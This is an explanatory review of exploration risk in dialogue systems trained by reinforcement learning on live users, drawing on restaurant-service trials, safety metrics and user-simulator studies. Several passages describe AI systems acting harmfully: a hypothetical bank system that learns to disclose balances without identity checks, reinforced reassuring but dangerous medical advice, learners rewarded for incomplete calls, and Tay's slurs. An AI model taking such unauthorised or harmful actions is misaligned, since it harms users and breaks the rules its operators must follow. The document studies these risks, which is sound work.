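# Exploration risk in dialogue systems that learn from live users

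## How a dialogue system learns by talking to people

A task-oriented dialogue system helps a person complete a specific task through conversation, such as finding a restaurant or booking a cinema ticket. The dialogue policy is the part of the system that chooses its next action. Developers can write the policy by hand or have a program learn it by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards the actions that scored well.

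A dialogue system that learns by talking to people sometimes takes an action to find out what effect it has. If the system is already in service, it tries these exploratory actions on customers with real requests. Exploration risk is the risk that such an action turns out badly for the customer.

### One turn through the system

The running example is a restaurant-information service for Cambridge, England. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used it in *Agent-Aware Dropout DQN for Safe and Efficient On-line Dialogue Policy Learning* for their experiments with simulated callers. Each restaurant has seven attributes, called slots. A caller can search by area, food, price range or name, and can ask for the address, phone number or postcode of any restaurant the system finds.

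Suppose a caller says, "Somewhere cheap in the north." The understanding component converts the speech into an abstract form, roughly *price range = cheap, area = north*. It often makes mistakes. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) gives word error rates of 15% to 30% in places such as cars and public spaces. Speech recognition has improved since, but those errors influenced how researchers designed all the later components.

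Because of them, the state tracker keeps a probability for each candidate value of each searchable slot, plus a probability for "none", meaning that the caller has not mentioned the slot. After the caller's sentence, the area slot might stand at 0.55 for north, 0.15 for south and 0.30 for "none", and the price slot at 0.90 for cheap and 0.10 for "none". The system searches the database using any value more probable than "none", so this search has two constraints, north and cheap.

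Next the policy picks one action from a list of sixteen, which the *Supplementary Materials for Agent-Aware Dropout DQN* (2017) set out in full:

| Action type | Number | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 1 | Asks the caller to say it again |
| Request | 3 | Asks for the area, the food or the price range |
| Confirm | 4 | Checks the most likely value of one searchable slot |
| Select | 4 | Asks the caller to pick between two values of one slot |
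| Offer | 4 | Suggests a restaurant that matches one, two, three or four constraints |

Here "confirm area" and "offer 2" both look reasonable. The generation component turns the policy's choice into a sentence, commonly by filling a template with values from the database. The caller answers, and the cycle starts again.

The policy chooses an action such as "offer 2", and ordinary code looks up the restaurant. Similarly, in a sample conversation from *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Systems with Large Action Spaces* (2018), the policy outputs only "inform", and the software fills in the name of a Turkish restaurant. This compression makes learning feasible, since Young and colleagues estimate that even a moderately sized system can have more than ten billion distinct full actions. Other research systems used action lists of similar length. A live telephone service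 for Cambridge restaurants in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) had 20 actions, and the film-booking system in *BBQ-Networks* (2017) had 39.

### State, action, reward and value

*A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the policy as an agent and the user as its environment. The state, *s*, summarizes what matters for the next decision from the conversation so far. In the restaurant service, it is the set of slot probabilities. The state can be much smaller in other systems. Singh, Litman and colleagues built NJFun, an experimental telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey, with only 62 possible states because they had few human conversations to learn from (*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, 2011). An action, *a*, is one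 item from the system's list. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, or a probability to every action in every state.

The reward is a number that measures how well a turn or a conversation went. It usually combines a small penalty for each turn, to discourage long conversations, with a large bonus if the user's task succeeds. Chen and colleagues used −0.05 per turn and +1 for success. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Affordable On-line Dialogue Policy Learning*, used −1 and +30. The bonus offsets 20 turns of penalties in the first scheme and 30 in the second, so the second penalizes each turn less relative to success. In the restaurant service, which uses the first scheme, a five-turn conversation earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 if it succeeds and −0.25 if it fails.

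Learning from a conversation requires some measure of whether it succeeded. A user simulator, a program that plays the user, has the user's goal and can check the outcome against it. A live service has to ask the user or guess. NJFun asked callers to say "good", "so-so" or "bad" before they hung up, but Chang and colleagues note that users of real applications rarely give feedback at the end of a conversation.

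Most of the reward arrives at the end of the conversation, but the policy has to choose actions before then. It can base these choices on the value function *Q(s, a)*, which is the total reward the system can expect from this point to the end of the conversation if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows a given policy from then on. Q-learning estimates this function for the best policy. If the learner had correct Q-values, it would only need to look up the sixteen values for the current state and take the action with the highest one.

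The learner starts without correct values and repairs its estimates after every turn. Q-learning, the standard method, does it with this update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward for the turn, *s′* is the state that follows, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in that state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Each update moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, as currently estimated.

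Say the current estimate for "offer 2" is 0.40. The system makes the offer, loses 0.05 for the turn, and reaches a state whose best action has an estimated value of 0.75. With γ = 1, the new target for the estimate is 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to that target, from 0.40 to 0.43. Over many conversations, these updates spread the effect of the final bonus back, turn by turn, to the early choices that led to it.

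A table cannot list a Q-value for every state when states are made of continuous probabilities, so a deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network. The network takes the state as input and outputs one value per action, and training reduces the squared difference between its output and the same target.

### Why the learner must explore

The update changes the estimate only for the action the system took. Singh and colleagues note that a learner cannot be expected to learn the value of an allowed action in a state where it has never tried that action. A policy that always picks the action with the highest current estimate can therefore get stuck on a mediocre one permanently.

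In the restaurant service, when a caller had specified only a type of food, the hand-written rules tended to offer a restaurant at once, while the policy that Chen and colleagues trained often asked for the area first. When they added this habit to the rules, the success rate, the share of conversations in which the user's task was completed, rose from 69.5% to 74.9%. Conversations grew from 4.58 to 5.16 turns on average, but the mean reward still went up. A learner that had only copied the original rules would have had no examples of asking for the area at that point.

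The simplest way to explore is epsilon-greedy choice. With probability ε the system picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. Developers usually start ε high and lower it as the estimates improve. In *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management*, Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017) tried starting values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 and lowered ε linearly to 0.05 over 4,000 training conversations. Their DQN did best when ε started at 0.3.

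If the system followed that schedule with real callers, 83% of five-turn conversations would include at least one random draw at ε = 0.3, and 23% still would at ε = 0.05. Over the whole schedule, the system would make about 3,500 random draws in 20,000 turns. One draw in sixteen would match the action the policy would have taken anyway, but most of the others would be actions the system had rated lower. Casanueva and colleagues ran all of this on simulated users, so the random questions inconvenienced no one.

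Exploration can be more selective. NJFun also chose actions at random while it gathered training data, but only in 42 of its states, and only between two actions that its designers considered sensible in each state. Other systems, such as the one in *Iterative Policy Learning in End-to-End Trainable Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models* (2017), give every action a probability and sample from that distribution, so they try promising actions much more often than poor ones.

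### Rules, imitation and trial and error

Hand-written rules need no exploration at all. The restaurant service had three, which the software checked in order:

1. If the top value of a slot has a probability between 0.1 and 0.6, confirm it.
2. Otherwise, if there is at least one usable search constraint, offer a restaurant.
3. Otherwise, ask for the value of a slot picked at random.

For the caller who wanted somewhere cheap in the north, the first rule applies to the area slot (0.55) and the system asks, "Did you say the north?" Anyone can read such a policy and predict its behaviour. Chen and colleagues described rules as the popular choice in commercial systems at the time. However, an expert must anticipate every situation, and the rules do not change until somebody edits them. Testing alternatives by hand is also slow. NJFun's 42 two-way choices allow 2⁴² possible policies, over four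 trillion, and a conventional trial compares only a handful.

Supervised imitation uses recorded conversations instead of rules written by an expert. The developer collects the conversations, labels each state with the action that a human operator took, and trains a model to predict the action from the state. Casanueva and colleagues list three weaknesses: the operators may not have acted well, the training ignores how an action affects the rest of the conversation, and the recordings may miss many of the states that the system will encounter.

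Reinforcement learning addresses all three in principle, since it scores actions by their later results and gathers its own experience. In practice, it does not always beat good rules. Casanueva and colleagues compared four learning algorithms with a carefully designed rule-based policy on 18 simulated tasks. The rules succeeded in 92.1% of conversations on average, and the best algorithm in 80.7% after 4,000 training conversations. In the restaurant service, a trained policy reached 76.7% against 69.5% for the rules, but there were only three rules, and they were crude. The rules reached 75.3% after being revised based on a study of the trained policy. The case for learning therefore rests less on beating expert-written rules at any one time than on the hope that a learned policy will keep improving without an expert's help.

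### Learning after release

Offline learning trains the policy on recorded conversations, without trying new actions on users. Online learning updates the policy from conversations with live users while the system is in service. A third approach, between these two, is to practice with a user simulator. Most research relied on simulators because, as Young and colleagues explain, there are rarely enough real people willing to help train a system.

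A caller's next sentence depends on what the system just did, so no number of recordings can show how the same caller would have responded if the system had done something else. If the system asked "Which area?", the recording includes the caller's answer but doesn't show how the caller would have responded to an immediate offer.

Learning from recorded conversations can also expose users to exploration, depending on how the recordings were made. NJFun learned in a batch, meaning the researchers collected conversations, computed the best policy from them and then installed it. The system chose its actions at random during those conversations, so users encountered exploratory actions even though the policy did not change while they talked.

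One reason developers wanted online learning, despite its awkwardness, is that stand-ins for real users are imperfect. Chen and colleagues point out that a policy trained on simulated or employed users has no guarantee of working well in real conditions. NJFun's callers were AT&T employees with six set tasks, one of which asked them to imagine being bored at home on a rainy afternoon and wanting to visit a museum. A person following such a script has little at stake if the system finds the wrong museum. Simulators can also produce input with too few errors. When Casanueva and colleagues trained Q-value-based policies on error-free input and tested them on noisy input, performance fell sharply, especially in the larger domains. That experiment took place entirely in simulation, so it measures the effect of one kind of mismatch but not the size of the gap between simulators and real callers.

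The other reason to learn from live users is that their requests and language change. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) lists a shifting environment among the difficulties of learning from a fixed set of labelled examples. Callers start making new requests or learn to speak to the system in clipped phrases, and a policy fixed at release cannot adapt. A released product also has a steady supply of users with real goals, such as finding a restaurant, which a laboratory lacks. Even so, Chang and colleagues reported in 2017 that real applications rarely used reinforcement learning, especially online, because a poor early policy drives away the users it needs to learn from.

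### Short lists and free text

The systems described so far choose from a short list of actions. Others, including chatbots built on large language models, generate free text piece by piece from a large vocabulary. Some research systems fall between these two types and train the policy and the generation component together.

The difference determines which safeguards are available. A developer can read all sixteen restaurant actions in a minute and remove one or block it in certain states. For example, the system shouldn't confirm the type of food with a caller who has not mentioned food. The software can apply the block before the policy chooses an action, so the blocked action never reaches a caller, however the learner explores. A short list can still contain harmful actions. The sixteen restaurant actions can waste a caller's time, but an action such as "charge the card" could do more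 harm.

A text generator has too many possible outputs for anyone to review, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words. The same dangerous advice can be worded in countless ways, so blocking individual words does little. A safeguard has to assess what a reply means, and that assessment can be mistaken. A system that picks at random from the restaurant list still produces a grammatical sentence, but choosing each word at random usually produces gibberish. Text generators therefore explore by sampling from their own probabilities. An exploratory reply can be as fluent as any other, and nothing in its wording shows that it is an experiment.

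## How exploratory actions harm users and the product

Even a low exploration rate can put random actions into most conversations. An epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 chooses a random action on one turn in ten, on average. The chance that an eight-turn conversation has no random actions is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so about 57% of conversations that long contain at least one.

Most of these draws waste a turn and do nothing worse. But suppose that one of the system's 16 actions is harmful and that the learned policy never picks it, so a caller can receive it only through a random draw. The chance on any one turn is 0.1 × 1/16 = 0.00625. Over eight turns it is

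$$1-(1-0.00625)^8 \approx 0.049$$

About 4.9% of conversations therefore contain the harmful action. Reducing ε to 0.01 lowers this to about 0.5%, which is still about 5,000 in every million conversations.

This estimate could be too high, because an action such as "charge the card" is harmful in some states and correct in others. It could also be too low, because a new learner's ratings of actions are mostly wrong. If the learner happens to rate a harmful action highest in some state, it will take that action there more than nine times in ten until enough bad results have lowered the rating.

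The random draws also continue after the learner has found that the action is bad. In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues (2011) consider epsilon-greedy choice a poor fit for real customers because it can pick any action, including those already known to work badly. With ε fixed, every further 10,000 conversations include another 490 harmful ones, long after the learner has stopped gaining anything from them.

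A more accurate reward does not prevent this harm, because the system is penalised only after it acts. *Parenting* (2019), a proposal for training agents under human guidance, argues that an agent whose reward function is inferred from people's judgements would still try dangerous actions repeatedly while learning which behaviour earns the most reward. NJFun's random choices avoided the problem because Singh and colleagues had made sure that any sequence of those choices could still complete the caller's task.

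### The Cambridge trial of 2011

Gašić and colleagues had a policy with no prior training learn from human callers. Their telephone service covered about 400 restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge, each with up to ten attributes. The policy chose among eleven actions based on a very compressed state, which consisted of the probabilities of the two most likely interpretations of the conversation, the share of the database that matched the most likely one, and the type of the caller's last action.

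The researchers recruited callers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and gave them randomly generated tasks. A typical task was to find a pub that allows children and has a television, and get its address, phone number and postcode. Each person could do up to 40 tasks. At the end of a call, they pressed 1 if they believed they had completed the task and 0 if not. The system received 20 points for a 1 and none for a 0, and lost a point for each turn. It started with a random policy, updated it after every call, and chose actions by a rule more cautious than epsilon-greedy. Over 24 days, 252 people made 2,960 calls.

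One of the early calls, on 29 May, went badly. The caller asked for a pub with a television, and the system suggested The Avery. When the caller asked whether it allowed children, the system read out the pub's phone number. The caller repeated the question, and the system asked whether they were looking for something with children. They said yes. The system then asked twice whether it could help with anything else. When the caller said no and goodbye, it said it would confirm their request for a French restaurant, and the caller said goodbye again. On 4 June, the system took only a few turns to suggest The Avery to another caller with a similar task, say that it allows children, and give all three contact details.

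For comparison, the researchers also collected calls with a purely random policy and with a policy trained entirely on a user simulator.

| | Random policy | During online learning | Simulator-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
| Calls that callers rated successful | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Calls in which the system gave everything the task required | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
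| Complete calls that callers rated successful | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Incomplete calls that callers rated successful | 26% | 57% | 68% |
| Speech recognition word error rate | 25.2% | 22.9% | 20.9% |

The learner improved quickly. Within 680 calls its success rate no longer differed significantly from that of the simulator-trained policy.

The table allows a rough estimate of the extra failed calls over the whole trial. If callers had rated the learning system as highly as the simulator-trained one, about 260 more of the 2,960 calls would have counted as successes. Measured by completed tasks, the gap is about 290 calls. Speech recognition was slightly worse during online learning, so not all of the gap comes from the learning. Learning from live callers saved the developers the several person-years of work that had gone into building the simulator, but it caused more calls to fail.

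Like NJFun's callers, though, these people were doing assigned tasks and had little at stake. The trial therefore measures failed calls but not how many customers would have given up on the service.

### How ratings reward failure

During online learning, callers rated 57% of the incomplete calls as successful. As a result, the learner received its 20-point bonus in roughly 780 calls, more than a quarter of the total, without completing the task.

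Callers rated incomplete calls as successes more often as the policy improved, giving a passing rating to 26% of them under the random policy and 68% under the simulator-trained one. Gašić and colleagues suggest that people easily recognise a failure when the system behaves erratically, but lean towards calling it a success when the conversation sounds sensible. Callers also marked down 20% of the calls in which the random policy had given them everything they needed, presumably because the rest of the conversation was so odd.

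A learner with no other source of reward treats these ratings as correct. If the system leaves out the postcode and the caller presses 1, the update raises the estimated value of the actions that led to that rating, including the early goodbye. In the trial, performance rose and fell in a slow cycle of about 1,500 calls instead of settling at a maximum. Around call 1,500, the callers' ratings and the actual completion rate began to diverge.

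Speech recognition also got worse later in the trial, but this doesn't seem to explain the trouble. At equal error rates, the policy succeeded more often in the second half of the calls than in the first. Two other experiments suggested that the ratings were the problem. In simulation, corrupting the user's input at error rates of up to 50% lowered success only a little, while giving the learner a wrong reward 30% of the time lowered it much more. The researchers then trained two policies offline, one on 1,952 recorded calls and the other on only the 1,362 in which the caller's rating agreed with actual completion. The second policy did better in simulated tests although it had 30% less data.

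Some of the "wrong" ratings may be fairer than they look. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* includes a call in which the task was to get a restaurant's phone number and address. The caller asked for the number, got it, forgot the address and rated the call a success. The system had answered every question correctly, and a customer who really needed the address would probably have asked for it. Real customers, when they rate calls at all, may therefore do so more consistently than paid callers.

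A later Cambridge trial, reported in *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (Gašić, Breslin and colleagues, 2013), removed doubtful ratings by letting the learner use a call only when the rating matched an automatic check of whether the system had given all the required information. Of 1,274 calls, 1,081 passed. This time learning was smooth, and after 1,000 calls the policy succeeded in 96.8% of test calls, against 93.5% for a simulator-trained policy. The check works only because the researchers had written the task themselves, whereas a public service has to find out what its callers want from what they say, and may still not know afterwards.

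*On-line Active Reward Learning* replaced the check with a statistical model that predicts whether a call succeeded and allows for mistaken ratings. Between calls 500 and 850, callers rated 90.9% of calls successful for the system with this model and 87.1% for a system that treated every rating as correct. So a developer can reduce the damage without knowing the caller's task, though the evidence again comes from paid callers.

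### Failed tasks, lost customers and dangerous acts

Exploration can cause a caller's task to fail, drive customers away, or lead the system to do something dangerous or illegal. These harms affect different people, and a system can limit one harm while causing another.

Failed tasks and annoyance are the most common harms and the easiest to observe, since they show up in the conversation itself. Chang and colleagues give an example from training in which their half-trained policy kept asking the simulated user to repeat whenever speech recognition confidence was low, until the user lost patience and ended the call. The 2013 Cambridge paper warns against distressing users with "poor performance and unpredictable behaviour". People who work on recommender systems have a similar worry. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) reports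 a common belief that exploration is worse for users in the short term.

#### The circle of bad policy and lost users

Chang and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which a poor policy gives users a bad experience, the bad experience drives users away, and the policy stays poor because the system has too few conversations to learn from.

Their diagram also marks the links a developer can break, including the system's unsafe behaviour and slow learning. They label the link in between "individual rationality" and mark it as unsolvable, because people sensibly stop using a service that doesn't work, and no training algorithm will change that.

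In a hypothetical service, 1,000 customers each call once a week, 55% of calls fail, and half of the customers whose call fails never call again. The service then loses 27.5% of its customers every week. If the policy never improved and no new customers arrived, the service would receive about 3,600 calls in total before it had no customers left. Chang and colleagues' learner, working without a teacher, needed about 3,200 simulated conversations to reach a 70% success rate, so it would barely have had enough calls. An improving policy would lose fewer customers along the way, so the outcome depends on whether it improves before too many of them leave.

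Chang and colleagues treat safety and learning speed as separate requirements because a policy that starts out terrible may put users off before it has learned anything, while one that starts out tolerable but improves slowly will exhaust their patience. Chen and colleagues add that a faster algorithm does not remove the first problem, because the worst conversations come at the beginning.

The circle is plausible, but nobody in this literature has observed it. Chang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both experimented on simulated users, who may end a call early but always return for the next one. *Automatic Curriculum Learning With Over-repetition Penalty for Dialogue Policy Learning* (2020) repeats the claim that bad experiences will leave a system short of real users. Operators of commercial services are better placed to find out how many customers a given amount of failure drives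 away. The number surely varies by service, since people will tolerate more failure from the only telephone line that can unblock their bank card than from a restaurant guide.

Users don't reliably leave when a system becomes less safe. *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (2023) describes a chatbot tuned on edits that its users had suggested. A version tuned only on edits that passed a safety filter scored 70.2% for safety, and its 30-day retention was 20.6% higher than a baseline model's. A version tuned without the filter scored 45.7%, and its retention was 27.6% higher than the baseline. When the developers added moderation to the unfiltered version, its safety score rose to 62.2% and its retention gain to 34.5%, the highest of the three. Some safety evidently helped keep users, but a developer who looked only at retention would have preferred the unfiltered model to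 the one with the highest safety score.

#### Dangerous and illegal acts

A single dangerous act can matter more than many wasted turns. In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) define safe behaviour as having no offensive or harmful effect on the people in the conversation. They give three examples of live settings in which exploration "could be fatal". A medical chatbot might give advice that endangers a patient. A system that supports people with depression might raise a subject that makes their condition worse. An in-car assistant might tell a driver to take a sharp left at speed, or startle them with a loud noise.

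The paper argues this without observing a case of it. Its experiments cover biased training data, chatbots' sensitivity to misspellings and paraphrases, and leaks of private information. None of them involves a system exploring on people, and the paper reports no death or injury caused by exploration.

Any dialogue system that learns from live users tries actions before it knows their effects, and no later update can undo an injury. The risk of injury therefore depends on whether any of the system's available actions can injure someone, which varies between systems. A policy limited to sixteen restaurant actions cannot injure anyone, but one that words its own medical advice can, as can one with a short list of actions that includes "tell the caller to stop taking the tablets".

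Henderson and colleagues also point out that testers can examine a fixed policy before release, but if the policy changes after every conversation, nobody has tested the version that talks to the thousandth user. They doubt that absolute guarantees of safety are possible in dialogue. They think a developer could give a conditional guarantee by training a model to recognise unsafe replies and setting an upper bound on how often the system produces replies that the model would flag. The value of this guarantee depends on how accurately the model recognises unsafe replies.

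An action can be illegal without hurting or even annoying the caller. For example, a bank's telephone system might try reading out the balance before checking who is calling. Most callers are the account holders, who get their balance in one fewer turn and rate the call a success. The resulting reward reinforces the action, and the system learns to disclose balances to anyone who calls. Bad medical advice can also be reinforced if it sounds reassuring, because the patient rates the conversation before the consequences appear.

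#### What happened to Tay

The best-known failure of a chatbot that learned from the public had a different cause. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter. Its website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that within hours Tay was repeating users' racist and political remarks and then producing its own. Microsoft first deleted the worst posts, then took Tay offline in less than 16 hours, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site.

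Microsoft had prepared its chatbot Tay for abuse with filters, user studies and stress tests. Peter Lee, a vice president at the company, blamed Tay's slurs on a coordinated attack by some users, who had exploited a vulnerability. Henderson and colleagues wrote that Tay repeated slurs that were in the material it had learned from.

Tay is good evidence that learning from the public can go wrong within a day, but weak evidence about exploration. On either account, the harm came from what Tay took in from its users, and neither involves Tay trying out insults to see how people would respond. Screening what it learned from users might have prevented the harm, but screening would not help in the 490 conversations at the start of this section, where every caller is polite and the harmful action comes from the learner's random draw.

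### The Risk Index and the safety loss

Before 2017, researchers mostly judged the safety of live learning by looking at training curves, which are open to interpretation when they cross. Two papers from the same group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University replaced this visual comparison with a numerical measure.

Chang and colleagues' version is the Risk Index. An operator first sets a threshold θ, the lowest success rate that the service can accept. Let *s(t)* be the success rate at point *t* in training. The shortfall θ − *s(t)* shows how bad things are at that moment, which they call disruptiveness. An indicator δ*(t)* equals 1 while the success rate is at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise, and adding it up over time gives the persistence of the trouble. The index combines the two over a training period of length *T*:

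$$RI = \int_0^T \bigl(\theta - s(t)\bigr)\,\delta(t)\,dt$$

On a graph, this is the area below the threshold line and above the training curve. Chen and colleagues' safety loss measures the same area as a sum over conversations, where *Sₐ* is the acceptable success rate, *Sₑ* the success rate at conversation *e*, and *E* the number of conversations:

$$L = \sum_{e=1}^{E} \max(0,\; S_a - S_e)$$

Suppose the success rate rises in a straight line from 45% to 65% over 2,000 conversations, and the threshold is 65%. The area between the success rate and the threshold is a triangle with a base of 2,000 and a height of 0.20, so the index is ½ × 2,000 × 0.20 = 200. This equals the number of extra failed conversations. The success rate averages 55% over the period, which gives 900 failures, compared with 700 for a service running at exactly 65%.

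Chang and colleagues measured an index of 202.9 for their learner without a teacher, very close to the worked example, which also used a threshold of 65%. When only 30% of the simulated users gave feedback, the index tripled to 608.2. Their reward rule explains much of the rise. The learner gets its success bonus only if the user reports a success, so a conversation that satisfies a user who gives no feedback is scored as a failure. When most users give no feedback, most successful conversations are scored this way. Advice from a simulated teacher, a policy trained beforehand, lowered the index under most of the schemes they tried.

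Chen and colleagues set their acceptable success rate at 69.5%, the rate achieved by their three hand-written rules. Over 10,000 simulated conversations, a plain deep Q-network without a teacher had a safety loss of 1,043.3, or about one more failure in every ten conversations than using the rules alone. Its success rate was still below the acceptable level over the last 2,000 conversations, at 68.4%. At that rate, another 10,000 conversations would produce about 110 more failures than the rules would.

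The figures from the two papers are not comparable, because the index depends heavily on the threshold. In the worked example, the same system and callers would give an index of 50 with a threshold of 55% and 400 with a threshold of 75%. Chang and colleagues set their threshold by judgement, but say that a real service should set it through a study of its users.

Adding up the shortfall can also give a short, severe drop in performance the same score as a long, mild one. A service that falls 40 percentage points below the threshold for 500 conversations and one that stays 5 points below it for 4,000 both score 200. If customers leave after one absurd call, as in the circle of lost users, the first service is probably in much more danger.

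Averaging also hides some of the harm. A conversation either succeeds or fails, so a success rate has to be averaged over many conversations. Chen and colleagues used a moving window of 1,000. If a policy that normally succeeds 75% of the time failed 50 callers in a row, the average over that window would fall only to about 71%, which is still above 69.5%, so the safety loss would not increase. The researchers also averaged over 40 training runs, while an operator gets only one. In the simulations for the 2011 Cambridge trial, four runs of the same learner fluctuated considerably, although the differences between them were not statistically significant.

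### What the success rate leaves out

Better thresholds and shorter windows would help the index count failed tasks more accurately, but it still would not measure danger. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the success rate simplifies user satisfaction. The simplification is much greater for dangerous acts, because the index counts them the same as any other failure.

Suppose two restaurant services each handle 10,000 conversations, and the threshold is a 65% success rate. The first completes 80% of its callers' tasks, but 490 of its conversations contain the harmful action from the start of this section. Its Risk Index is zero, which Chang and colleagues define as "absolutely safe". The second never takes a harmful action but completes only 64% of tasks, so its index is 100. Even if all 490 harmful conversations count as failures, the first service's index is still zero, because they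 are among the 2,000 failures that an 80% success rate allows. The bank that reads out balances too early does even better by this measure, because its violations are counted as successes.

An operator who cares about such acts has to count them separately, and needs many conversations before the count is informative. If testers review 1,000 conversations and find no dangerous act, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service with a million conversations would have about 3,000 dangerous acts.

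## Training before release and careful choice of what to try

A policy makes fewer bad attempts on its first customers if it starts with reasonable estimates of each action's value. It can learn these before release by practising on a simulated user or from recorded conversations. After release, the developer can also replace epsilon-greedy's random draws with a rule that mostly tries actions whose value is still uncertain.

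### Practising on a simulated user

Training with a user simulator lets the policy make its worst mistakes with a program rather than live users. *BBQ-Networks* trained each of its film-booking policies on 20,000 simulated conversations. Collecting that many calls at the pace of the 2011 Cambridge trial would have taken more than five months.

*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) credits the widely used agenda-based design to a 2007 paper by Jost Schatzmann and colleagues. The simulated user has a goal, made up of constraints and requests, and an agenda, which is a stack of things it still has to say with the most urgent on top. In the Cambridge restaurant service, a caller who wants the phone number of a cheap restaurant in the north might start with this agenda:

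1. Say that the price should be cheap.
2. Say that the area should be north.
3. Ask for the phone number.
4. Say goodbye.

On each turn the simulator takes one or more items off the top of its agenda. If it takes two, it outputs "Somewhere cheap in the north." If the system then asks about food, the simulator puts "any food will do" on top of the agenda and outputs it next. If the system offers a restaurant in the south, the simulator adds a correction. *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation* (2020) ends the conversation when the agenda is empty.

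According to *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, agenda-based simulation is a probabilistic framework, and it is a common mistake to describe these simulators as following predefined rules, as Kwan and colleagues do. A developer can randomize how many items the simulator takes from its agenda, or which items it adds, so that one goal produces many different conversations. The simulator in *BBQ-Networks* also made random mistakes to imitate errors in speech recognition and language understanding.

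The weakness is that the learner finds whatever earns reward from this particular simulator. The simulated caller above answers every question and loses patience only if programmed to. Under the scoring of the 2011 Cambridge trial, a policy that asks for the area, the food and the price before it offers anything loses only 3 of the 20 points it earns for a success, and the simulator never hangs up, as some real callers would. A real caller may also ask for "somewhere near the station", which no item on the agenda covers, and the policy then has to act in a state it never encountered in training.

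*Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) calls the gap between simulators and people the major limitation of training with simulated users. In *Rescue Conversations from Dead-ends* (2024), Zhao, Dastani and colleagues measured success with both simulated and human users, comparing a standard deep Q-network with a version that detects hopeless conversations and tries to rescue them. The simulated figures come from the end of training, and the human ones from 68 evaluators, who held 340 conversations with each system in each domain.

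| Domain and system | Success with simulated users | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Films, standard | 57.5% | 37.6% |
| Films, with rescue | 80.2% | 50.0% |
| Restaurants, standard | 41.1% | 27.2% |
| Restaurants, with rescue | 75.8% | 39.1% |
| Taxis, standard | 63.0% | 34.9% |
| Taxis, with rescue | 78.2% | 44.1% |

Every system did worse with people than in simulation, and the better system's advantage shrank, falling from 35 percentage points to 12 in the restaurant domain. A developer who relied on the simulated figures to decide whether a policy was ready for customers would have greatly underestimated how many calls would fail. Part of the drop may come from the test conditions, because evaluators could abandon a conversation they thought was making no progress, and one in five of their tasks had no exact match in the database.

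A simulator-trained policy can still be a much better starting point than a random one, as the 2011 Cambridge trial showed. Accounting for the simulator's possible errors can make this training more trustworthy. *Safe Evaluation of Dialogue Management*, by El Asri and Trischler, includes uncertainty about the simulated user's behaviour in the reward. They report more accurate evaluation and more efficient exploration, though they describe the work as preliminary.

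### Language models as simulated users

Developers now often have a large language model play the user. Some of these simulators still use an agenda. The one in *Simulating User Diversity in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models* (2025) draws heavily on Schatzmann's design, and *ARGUS* (2026) is also agenda-driven. A language model can word the same request in far more ways than an agenda with fixed templates can, but it may not behave like a real customer. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that few researchers had compared simulated and human users directly.

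Two groups have since done so on τ-bench, which tests how an AI agent handles customer-service requests using a database and a set of company policies. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people work through τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks and compared them with 31 language-model simulators. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 by averaging six measures: its communication style, how it gives information, how it asks for clarification, how it reacts to errors, how often the agent succeeds with it, and how it rates the agent.

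The style and behaviour scores compare how often a trait appears. If *M* is the simulator's figure for a trait and *H* the human figure, the score is

$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

so a simulator that is polite twice as often as people are scores 67. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7 overall. The best simulator scored 76.0, and four models that other researchers had specially trained to imitate users or sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

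The simulators were too cooperative. They gave complete information at the start, rarely seemed unsure and tended to work around the agent's errors without complaint, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. Their reactions to errors varied widely in quality. GPT-5.1 scored 88.1, close to the human 93.5, while Claude 3 Haiku scored 56.9. The simulators also rated the agent too generously, with GPT-5.1 overrating its overall performance by 18% of the scale. A policy trained with such a simulator would learn the wrong lesson about mistakes, because the simulator neither objects to an error nor lowers its rating for it.

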